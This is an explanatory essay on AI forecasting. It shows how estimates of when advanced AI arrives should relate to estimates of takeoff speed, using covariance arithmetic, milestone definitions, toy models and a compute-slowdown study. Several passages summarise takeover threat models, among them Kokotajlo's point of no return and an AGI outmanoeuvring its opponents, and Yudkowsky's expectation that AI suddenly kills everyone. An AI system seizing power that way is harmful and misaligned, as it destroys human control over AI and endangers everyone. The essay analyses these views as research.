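# How forecasts of when advanced AI arrives should relate to forecasts of how fast the transition goes

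## Arrival date, takeoff speed and the dispute over how they go together

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence has two parts, the year in which AI reaches some stated level of ability and the time it takes to go from very useful AI to AI that vastly outperforms people. Forecasters call the first "timelines" and the second "takeoff". Each can be forecast alone, but if the two are connected, a forecaster who revises one should also revise the other. Suppose you learned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work of a human professional, would come years earlier than you had thought. Should you expect the transition to be faster or slower?

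Some forecasters moved their arrival dates earlier in November 2026, and a reader who accepts the new dates still has to decide whether to keep an older estimate of takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular AI forecasts, tracks a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had put a 50% chance on reaching that milestone before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely to come in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work down much. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the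 following year.

### The terms

The arrival date is the date on which AI reaches a stated milestone. The milestone must be stated because "AGI" has several definitions, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out. Some are based on economically valuable work, some on the ability to pursue goals independently, and some on how much AI changes society. Here, AGI means AI that can do about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, following *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). A cognitive task is any work that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and the thinking part of a plumber's job, but not the physical part.

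Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that was only as good as competent accountants, programmers, lawyers and other professionals would be AGI but would fall well short of superintelligence.

Takeoff duration is the calendar time between a stated start milestone and a stated end milestone, and a fast takeoff is a short one. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) traces the classic usage, in which takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence, to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sarma and colleagues summarise Bostrom's categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). Other authors use a different starting point. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends at 100%, which is about where Bostrom's begins.

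Forecasters often use effective compute to express both parts of the forecast on one scale. Effective compute is the number of operations used to train an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of a calculation), multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More efficient algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may achieve as much as ten with the software of 2020. A developer who uses ten times as many operations and algorithms ten times as efficient raises effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). On this scale, the arrival date is when effective compute reaches the level AGI requires, and the takeoff duration is the time it takes to rise from the level of the start milestone to the level of the end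 milestone.

Effective compute is a less solid scale than it looks, because you need a measure of ability before you can measure it. To call one algorithm ten times as efficient as another, you have to compare how much computing each needs to reach the same ability. The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and add that they increasingly doubt that a single number for training compute can determine how capable a system is. Effective compute is still the common unit in the quantitative models, so readers need to understand it to follow them.

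### Four combinations and a sign

Advanced AI could arrive early or late, and takeoff could be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called these a "two-by-two matrix" in a strategy statement of February 2023. The forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes the passage, which says that many at the company thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four.

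A forecaster can divide 100% probability among four outcomes: early and fast, early and slow, late and fast, and late and slow. If most of it is on early and fast or late and slow, news of an early arrival should make the forecaster expect a faster takeoff, because most of the probability left after ruling out late arrival is on fast takeoff. If most of it is on early and slow or late and fast, the same news should make the forecaster expect a slower takeoff. If the ratio of fast to slow is the same for early and late arrival, learning the date should not change the forecast of speed.

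Covariance is the standard measure of this leaning. For an arrival date A and a takeoff duration D, it is the average of the product of their distances from their own averages:

Cov(A, D) = E[(A − E[A]) × (D − E[D])]

where E stands for "the average, weighted by probability". Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let an early arrival be 2028 and a late one 2036, each with probability one half, so that the average is 2032. Let a fast takeoff last one year and a slow one five, again at even odds, with an average of three. In the early and fast case the date is four years below its average and the duration two years below its own, and the product of −4 and −2 is +8. The late and slow case also gives +8, since both numbers are above average. The early and slow case gives −8, and so does the late and fast case. The covariance is the average of these products, each counted according to its probability,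 and its sign depends on which diagonal of the square holds more belief.

A positive covariance between arrival date and takeoff duration means that earlier arrival goes with shorter takeoff, which is the early-fast pattern. A negative covariance means that earlier arrival goes with longer takeoff, the early-slow pattern. The signs are easy to reverse by mistake because people talk about takeoff speed, which is high when duration is low. The same early-fast belief therefore gives a negative covariance between arrival date and speed.

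The covariance is an average over the whole forecast, so its single sign can hide a relation that changes direction. If a forecaster thinks takeoff gets longer as the arrival date moves from 2028 to 2035, then shorter again for dates after 2050, the covariance reflects only whichever tendency weighs more. It also can't be calculated from past cases, because the transition to AGI will happen only once. It describes a forecaster's uncertainty and has to come from an argument or a model about what would make AGI early and what would make takeoff short.

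For the same reason, a pattern among forecasters is weak evidence about the pattern that any one forecast should have. Cotra suspects that many people who are not much worried about extinction from AI combine very short timelines to AGI with very long ones to AI transforming the world. Within that group, early arrival would go with a slow transition, but we could infer little from this about how any of them would change their view of speed if their arrival date changed. Part of the pattern may also come from word choice. Cotra argues that the people with the very shortest timelines disproportionately use "AGI" to mean a milder milestone, which comes sooner and leaves more progress to be made before superintelligence.

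### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether an earlier arrival of advanced AI would mean a slower or a faster takeoff. The view that early arrivals would be gradual and late ones sharp goes back to a conference talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, which Sandberg summarised in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They argued that a late AI would have a large stock of cheap computing hardware already available to it. OpenAI took the same view in a 2023 statement, which said that shorter timelines were "more likely to lead to a slower takeoff". The main quantitative models, which came later than the talk, support the opposite view. In Davidson's, for instance, the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff tends to be. However, the two sides sometimes measure different periods. Sandberg and Shulman were discussing what follows the first human-level AI,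 whereas Davidson's headline figure covers the years leading up to it, so both could in principle be right.

### Why the two parts need one forecast

A joint forecast is one probability distribution over arrival date and takeoff duration together. It contains more than two separate forecasts do, and the extra content can be large. Take three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Chen, who agree completely about each part: all of them give 50% to an early arrival and 50% to a fast takeoff. Ana thinks that the early worlds are exactly the fast ones. Ben thinks that the early worlds are exactly the slow ones, and Chen sees no connection. Using the invented dates and durations from above, their joint forecasts look like this:

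| | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late and fast | Late and slow | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | +8 |
| Chen | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Ben | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | −8 |

If a forecaster gives 50% to early arrival and 50% to a fast takeoff, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It cannot exceed 50%, because the worlds that are both early and fast are a subset of the early ones. It can be zero, because all of the fast worlds could be late ones. In general, the probability of both is at most the smaller of the two separate probabilities, and at least their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative. Someone who gave 70% to early and 60% to fast would therefore have to give between 30% and 60% to both.

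Ana, Ben and Chen would give identical answers if surveyed about dates and then about speeds. But if they learned that AGI was definitely coming in 2028, Ana would become certain of a fast takeoff, Ben would consider one impossible, and Chen would stay at 50%. Nobody could have predicted from their separate forecasts of date and speed which of them would respond in which way.

They also disagree about when superintelligence comes, if we let the takeoff run from AGI to superintelligence. Ana expects it in 2029 or in 2041. Ben expects it in 2033 or in 2037. The average is 2035 for both, but Ana gives even odds to superintelligence before 2030 and Ben gives none. Behind this is a general fact about sums:

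Var(A + D) = Var(A) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(A, D)

Here Var is the variance, the usual measure of how spread out a forecast is. The early-fast pattern widens the forecast of the transition's end date, and the early-slow pattern narrows it. A forecaster who estimates the two parts separately and adds them as if they were independent will understate the chance of a very early end if the early-fast pattern is right, and overstate it if the early-slow pattern is right.

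The "soon and sudden" combination leaves the least time to prepare, both before AGI and during the transition. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. Ben can count on some of that time in every world he thinks possible, since even an early AGI would be followed by five slow years. But in half of Ana's worlds, AGI is close and the takeoff lasts a single year, so any safeguards the transition needs would have to be nearly ready before it starts. People who now agree that some form of powerful AI is near still disagree sharply about whether to slow it down, and Cotra attributes much of that disagreement to how fast they expect things to move afterwards.

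A joint forecast also has to estimate arrival date and takeoff speed under the same conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now state that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. If someone pairs one of those dates with a takeoff estimate that allows for a long regulatory pause, the covariance between the two is meaningless because they rest on different assumptions.

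## Choosing the start and end milestones

AGI marks the start of takeoff as Bostrom defines it and the end as Davidson defines it, so a forecast that AGI will come early can refer to either point. The choice of definition can change the sign of the covariance between arrival date and takeoff duration, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

### The arithmetic of start and end dates

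Call the start date S, the end date E and the duration D. By definition E = S + D, so a takeoff that starts in 2030 and lasts four years ends in 2034. Putting S + D in place of E gives

Cov(E, D) = Cov(S + D, D) = Cov(S, D) + Var(D)

because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if the forecaster is certain how long takeoff will last. Dating arrival by the end milestone therefore always adds a push towards the early-fast pattern. The reason is simple: a long takeoff is one of the things that make an end date late. The link between takeoff length and AGI date in Davidson's model includes this push.

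Chen, the forecaster from the earlier example, sees no connection between when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. Chen gives even odds to a start in 2028 or 2036, and even odds to a duration of one year or five. The covariance between arrival date and duration is 0 if Chen dates arrival by the start, and 4, the variance of the duration, if Chen dates it by the end.

Dating arrival by the end instead of the start can also flip the sign of the covariance. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dana, gives even odds to the same two start dates, and is sure that a 2028 start would mean an eleven-year takeoff and a 2036 start a one-year takeoff. Dating arrival by the start gives a strong early-slow pattern, with a covariance of −20. But the early start leads to an end in 2039 and the late start to an end in 2037, so the earlier end goes with the shorter takeoff. Adding the variance of the duration, 25,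 to −20 gives a covariance of +5, an early-fast pattern.

The end-dated covariance is positive for any forecaster who is more uncertain about the duration, D, than about the start date, S. It equals Var(D) + Cov(S, D), and Cov(S, D) can't be more negative than minus the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). If D has the larger standard deviation, Var(D) is larger than that product, so the sum is positive.

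The start date is not a neutral choice either, because the same identity gives Cov(S, D) = Cov(E, D) − Var(D). Someone who thinks the date of superintelligence is unrelated to the length of takeoff must also think earlier starts go with longer takeoffs.

### Rival measures of takeoff

Forecasters also have to decide whether their start and end milestones measure AI's capabilities or its impact on the world. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines capabilities takeoff speed as how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and impact takeoff speed as how quickly its effect on the world grows. Bostrom's and Davidson's milestones concern capabilities. AI could reach Davidson's milestone of being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks while companies had automated far fewer.

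In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an impact measure that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, Christiano puts recent world growth at 3 to 4% a year, which would double output in about twenty years. The test has the advantage of using numbers that statisticians already publish, but it gives a yes or a no instead of a duration.

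Under Christiano's test, very early arrival nearly rules out a slow takeoff, whatever one believes about the technology. Suppose the economy has just had two ordinary years of 3.5% growth and the first one-year doubling will begin two years from now. Takeoff would count as slow only if output grew by about 37% in each of the next two years. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if the upheaval came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano replied that important assumptions behind it would have failed.

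Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that forecasters overrate world output as a measure of both arrival and takeoff. For arrival, Kokotajlo cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each might require different abilities and follow them after a different delay, so they could come years apart, in either order. Speeding up the whole economy takes new factories and robots, as well as AI cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could not speed up the whole economy, but it might still be the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity.

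For takeoff, Kokotajlo would look at conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether progress is spread over many projects. Christiano's test can misclassify a transition in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, everyone can see AI improving for years, but new products take so long to spread that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, which would count as fast under the test. In another, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and abruptly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the transition would be classed as slow.

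These cases are good reasons against using output as a stand-in for capability or danger. They are weaker reasons for adopting Kokotajlo's replacement, because nobody could observe a point of no return as it passed, and people might disagree about its date even afterwards. Kokotajlo concedes that this definition of takeoff is imprecise but argues that it at least captures what matters.

Yudkowsky doubts that the transition would show up in economic output at all. He mainly expects the economy to grow about 5% a year, partly because regulation would limit the economic effect of earlier AI products, until AI suddenly kills everyone. The first one-year doubling of output might then be an AI consuming the solar system. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarks that measuring the transition by GDP would probably still work if someone could put a dollar value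 on whatever AIs built for themselves after wiping out humanity.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a measure between capability and output, which is the speed of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028, for example, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs, so the change takes years.

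In the fast view, too, the length of the takeoff depends on what is measured. Cotra notes that in that scenario AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology would stay nearly flat and then advance suddenly. Two forecasters describing the same events could therefore report a takeoff of about three years if they measured cognitive abilities, or of months if they measured physical technology.

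| Measure | Start | End | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Start |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | End |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling of world output | One-year doubling | None |
| Cotra | AI does all the intellectual work of science | Technology that people would have needed centuries to develop | Close to the start |

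### Does slower takeoff mean faster progress?

In a section of his 2018 essay titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argued that people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one mostly agree about what happens after superintelligence but disagree about what happens before it. Those who expect a slow takeoff think weaker AI will already have changed the world greatly by then. A slow takeoff therefore seems to mean that AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

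The claim depends on holding the end point fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2036 in every case, a one-year takeoff starts in 2035 and a five-year takeoff starts in 2031. In the notation above, E has no variance, so Cov(E, D) is zero and Cov(S, D) is −Var(D). Earlier starts therefore go with slower takeoffs as a matter of arithmetic, regardless of any facts about AI.

Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in the 2021 transcript, called this framing "disingenuous". People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from the present, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky added that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable is "not a fixed point in time", because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. On the graph that Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow curve begins to rise a little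 before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own high point later. Some invented dates bring out the difference:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's comparison | 2035 to 2036 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Yudkowsky's comparison | 2035 to 2036 | Late 2035 to 2040 |

In Christiano's comparison, the longer takeoff starts four years earlier. In Yudkowsky's, the longer takeoff starts slightly later and ends four years later, so earlier arrival goes with a faster takeoff whether the start or the end marks arrival.

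Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for joint forecasts. Christiano's comparison is correct for someone who knows when superintelligence will arrive and wants to know what comes before it. A forecaster who is unsure of that date can't hold it fixed, and beliefs that lead them to expect a longer takeoff may well also change when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

In the conversation that followed, Christiano defended the substance of the view more than the framing. He argued that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a world-ending AI. If some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would be the one to take off. If he is right, large effects do come sooner than someone expecting a sudden jump would think, but his argument does not rely on subtraction. Yudkowsky countered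 that a system just short of a threshold may achieve almost nothing. In a nuclear pile, for example, a chain reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, and grows if each causes 1.001. Their main disagreement is whether AI improving AI has a threshold of this kind.

A related argument is that smooth takeoffs finish earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, more advanced systems do 5% or 50%, and an AGI does all of it. Every step before AGI speeds up the next one. For this reason, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, weakly expects smooth takeoffs to finish sooner on average than sharp ones. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. If smooth takeoffs are also long, Cov(E, D) is negative and Cov(S,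 D) is even more negative.

Cotra leans toward the opposite view, that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for the full automation of science. They disagree partly because they use "slow" differently. Cotra is comparing how long the transition takes after that milestone, whereas Raemon is comparing smooth progress with progress that jumps, and a smooth takeoff can still be quick. Raemon's post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, proposes calling these two kinds of takeoff "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time, and worries that policymakers will make the same mistake.

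### When AGI means different things

The start of the takeoff has a similar problem because forecasters mean different things by "AGI". If those with the shortest timelines tend to mean a milder AGI, as Cotra argues, part of the difference between takeoff forecasts comes from how forecasters define the term.

Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still report different AGI dates and takeoff speeds. Suppose both expect AI that handles much routine office work in 2027, AI that matches human professionals in 2030 and superintelligence in 2034. The one who calls the 2027 system AGI reports a seven-year takeoff, while the one who reserves the term for the 2030 system reports a four-year takeoff. Anyone comparing their answers would see the earlier AGI date paired with the slower takeoff, even though the forecasters differ only in what they call AGI.

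The size of the effect follows from the same arithmetic. Say that a forecaster's own version of AGI comes w years before the standard one. The reported start is then S − w and the reported duration D + w. If w is unrelated to S and D,

Cov(S − w, D + w) = Cov(S, D) − Var(w)

The more forecasters differ in what they mean by AGI, the stronger the spurious link between early arrival and a slow transition in their forecasts. Cotra gives no figures for how much they differ, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Differences in how survey questions are worded can distort comparisons in the same way.

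A single forecaster can make this mistake too. They might picture an impressive assistant when estimating the chance of AGI by 2028, but a full replacement for professionals when estimating the chance of AGI in 2040. The early-AGI scenarios would then seem to have long takeoffs because they started from a lower level of ability.

### Putting forecasts in the same terms

A forecaster should write down both milestones before giving any dates. For a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, the earlier definitions of those terms will work. Two people watching the same events should be able to agree roughly when each milestone passed, and phrases like "things get crazy" are too vague for that. When Yudkowsky suggested that the AI field might feel crazy less than four years before the end, Christiano answered that they would have to be careful about what "crazy" meant. Christiano named signs such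 as Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, while Yudkowsky had been thinking of people privately wondering whether the warnings were right.

Forecasters should use the same start and end milestones for the arrival date, the duration and every scenario, and should say which milestone counts as arrival. If one forecast dates arrival by the end milestone and another by the start, they should subtract the variance of the duration from the end-dated covariance between arrival date and duration before comparing its sign with that of the start-dated covariance.

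Other people's forecasts need to be converted to the same start and end milestones before they can be compared. If someone says "AGI in 2027, then a seven-year takeoff" and means the milder AGI, the start date should be when they expect AI to match human professionals. If they expect that in 2030, their forecast becomes a 2030 start and a four-year takeoff. If someone uses Davidson's milestones and says "AGI in 2033, after a four-year takeoff", their AGI date can be used directly as the start date, but their four years cover the period before AGI, not the time from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who predicts only that takeoff will be slow by Christiano's test has given neither a start date nor a duration, and it is better to leave those entries blank than to guess them from the word "slow".

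## Finding the sign from shared causes, with a worked example

After fixing the milestones, the forecaster can then ask what could change both the arrival date and the takeoff duration. Faster growth in effective compute, for example, would make takeoff start sooner and take less time. Other causes push the two in opposite directions. The sign of the covariance therefore depends on which causes the forecaster is most unsure about, as a model with four quantities can show.

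### A small model

Suppose that the start milestone requires *a* orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's best AI systems have, and that the end milestone requires *G* OOMs more than the start. Effective compute grows by *g* OOMs a year. During takeoff it grows *m* times as fast, because AI does part of the research and investors put in more money. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so the years until takeoff starts, S, and the years it lasts, D, are

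S = a / g

D = G / (m × g)

Davidson first estimated takeoff in the same way, before running a more detailed simulation. The distance was 4 OOMs. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by about 0.4 once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used for a single training run. At an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff would last eight years. In Davidson's simulations, automation cut the time by a factor of about 2.5.

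The numbers in the cases below are illustrative. They are round figures that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

**Uncertain growth.** Let a = 6, G = 4 and m = 2, and suppose growth is equally likely to be 1 or 2 OOMs a year. At 1 OOM a year, takeoff starts in six years and lasts two. At 2 OOMs a year, it starts in three years and lasts one. The earlier start goes with the shorter takeoff, so this is the early-fast pattern, and the covariance between start time and duration is +0.75.

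**Uncertain gap.** Here the forecaster knows that the end milestone is 10 OOMs away, but not how much of that distance lies after the start milestone. Growth is 1 OOM a year and m is 2. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the start is 8 OOMs away, so takeoff begins in eight years and lasts one. If the gap is 6 OOMs, takeoff begins in four years and lasts three. This is the early-slow pattern, with a covariance of −2.

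Davidson's model contains this second relation too. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three if the difficulty of AGI is held constant. In the small model, development covers each OOM m times as fast during takeoff as before it, so a smaller gap leaves more OOMs to cover at the slower pace. Each year taken off the takeoff therefore adds m − 1 years to the end date. With m = 2, a takeoff two years shorter ends two years later. With m = 2.5, the speed-up from automation in Davidson's simulations, it ends three years later, which matches the post's figure. With m = 1, the end date does not move, as in Christiano's comparison. Davidson's overall result is still early-fast, because the difficulty of AGI is unknown and an easier AGI leaves room for only a smaller gap.

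If the forecaster is unsure only about a, the distance to the start of takeoff, the start date varies but the duration doesn't, so the two are uncorrelated. For example, if a is either 4 or 8, with G = 4, g = 1 and m = 2, takeoff starts in four or eight years and lasts two years either way.

That changes if conditions differ at later dates. Suppose growth halves after six years. The nearer start still comes in four years, and its takeoff ends just as the slowdown begins. The farther start now comes in ten years, and its takeoff lasts four years, so the pattern is early-fast. Suppose instead that growth stays at 1 but m is 4 for the later start, because more computing hardware is available by then for AI to use at once. The later takeoff then lasts only one year, so the pattern is early-slow. If growth halved and m doubled, their effects on the duration would cancel out, because it depends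 on their product.

| What is uncertain | Earlier start | Later start | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | In 3 years, lasts 1 | In 6 years, lasts 2 | Early-fast |
| Gap, with total distance fixed | In 4 years, lasts 3 | In 8 years, lasts 1 | Early-slow |
| Distance to the start | In 4 years, lasts 2 | In 8 years, lasts 2 | None |
| Distance to the start, growth slows later | In 4 years, lasts 2 | In 10 years, lasts 4 | Early-fast |
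| Distance to the start, m rises later | In 4 years, lasts 2 | In 8 years, lasts 1 | Early-slow |

Forecasters disagree about the last two rows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a model in which earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who use it, was not sure this was right, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated before a late takeoff.

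### Combining the causes

Most forecasters are unsure about growth and about the gap. Suppose one of them gives even odds to the uncertain-growth case and the uncertain-gap case. That leaves four equally likely scenarios:

| Case | Start (years from now) | Duration (years) | End (years from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Growth of 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gap of 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Gap of 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

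The covariance with the duration is about −0.44 for the start, an early-slow pattern, and +0.25 for the end, an early-fast pattern. As in Dana's forecast, dating arrival by the end instead of the start flips the sign.

The law of total covariance separates the contributions. When a forecast is a mixture of cases,

total covariance = average covariance within the cases + covariance between the cases' averages

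Within the cases, the start-dated covariances are +0.75 for growth and −2 for the gap, which average −0.625. The second term adds +0.1875 because the growth case is both earlier and faster on average. Its takeoff starts after 4.5 years rather than 6 and lasts 1.5 years rather than 2. The two terms sum to −0.4375, which rounds to the −0.44 above.

The same breakdown suggests that the end-dated figure of +0.25 is fragile. The end-dated covariance is +1 within the growth case and −1 within the gap case, and these cancel. The whole +0.25 therefore comes from the difference between the cases' averages, which exists only because the growth case allows for growth of 2 OOMs a year and the gap case does not.

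The sign also depends on how much probability the forecaster puts on the growth case. With these numbers, the start-dated pattern is early-fast only if that case gets more than two thirds of the probability, while the end-dated pattern is early-fast if it gets more than about 38%. Between 38% and 67%, the sign depends on which milestone counts as arrival.

### Which quantities are most uncertain?

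By Davidson's figures, the gap is far more uncertain than growth. The best guess for the gap was 4 OOMs, with a plausible range of about 1 to 8, so at a constant speed the length of takeoff could vary eightfold. Growth was uncertain mainly because of software. Most measurements in particular areas of AI found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, while Davidson cautiously assumed 2.5 years for AGI. Doubling every 2.5 years adds 0.12 OOMs a year and doubling every year adds 0.30, so switching to the faster rate would raise an overall growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year by a little over a third. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring AGI two to five years closer and also speed up takeoff, as in the uncertain-growth case but in a full-scale model.

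The very uncertain gap produced the early-slow pattern in the example only because the forecaster knew the total distance to the end milestone. With that total fixed, each OOM added to the gap shortened the distance to the start by one OOM. If the forecaster knew the distance to the start instead, a larger gap would lengthen takeoff without changing the start date, so the start-dated covariance would be zero and the end-dated covariance would be positive. The same holds if m is the only uncertain quantity.

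The example fixes the total distance to AGI, which helps isolate one cause but poorly describes what forecasters know. They are unlikely to know the distance to AGI better than the distance to AI that does a fifth of cognitive work, which is closer to existing systems. Davidson describes the computing needed for AGI as highly uncertain. For most forecasters, uncertainty about the gap should therefore do less to produce an early-slow pattern than the example suggests.

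Growth may also be less predictable than Davidson's figures imply. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson's model assumed. It also says there is a significant chance that growth in computing, labour and other inputs will slow soon, as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Such a slowdown would matter for the joint forecast because it would affect late takeoffs more than early ones.

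### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a research note (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025), estimates the delay to AI progress that slower growth in computing would cause. It measures progress with the time horizon, the statistic in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of software tasks. A system with a two-hour time horizon at 50% reliability is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The system itself usually works faster than that.

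Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power too, and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power available for experiments keeps growing. A compute slowdown would therefore slow both the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

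If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research computing, the result is a simple proportion:

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

where c is a constant. If research computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The step to a constant c relies on the record from 2019 to 2025, when both quantities grew at steady exponential rates.

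To test part of this theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect training compute. If the theory is right, a given multiple of training compute should always multiply the time horizon by the same amount in both families. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in 30 data points. That rose to 95% after correcting for the larger Llama models having trained on no more data than the smaller ones. The estimated slope implies that ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

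Whitfill and colleagues do not regard this evidence as decisive, since it comes from only two families and the gains seem to level off slightly for the largest models. The comparison also holds algorithms constant, so it can't show that algorithms would improve more slowly if computing did. That effect makes up about half of the predicted slowdown in the note's estimates for OpenAI.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computing, which stays close to the historical growth rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays would be longer. For example, a one-week time horizon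 at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

These delays postpone the milestones and also lengthen the interval between them. In the main forecast, the slowdown delays the one-week time horizon by about two years and the one-month horizon by about four. Going from a week to a month is about two doublings, which would take about fourteen months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The slowdown adds roughly two years, for a total of more than three. A forecaster who is unsure whether the slowdown will happen should therefore expect later starts to go with longer durations, which is the early-fast pattern.

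### How far the slowdown forecast can be trusted

The forecast assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software, without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues call this a software-only singularity and say their model excludes it. In the model, only computing power for experiments limits research on algorithms, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. They call this assumption contestable and expect the forecast to hold only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

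They also tried adding human researchers to the model. If staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth of computing would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving human researchers out of the model therefore makes little difference, but leaving out AI researchers could matter more, because their numbers could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

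In the small model, a very large m represents a software intelligence explosion. If m were 20 instead of 2 in the uncertain-growth case, takeoff would last about ten weeks with slow growth and about five with fast growth. Earlier arrival would still go with faster takeoff, but a forecaster could ignore this for most purposes because takeoff would be short either way.

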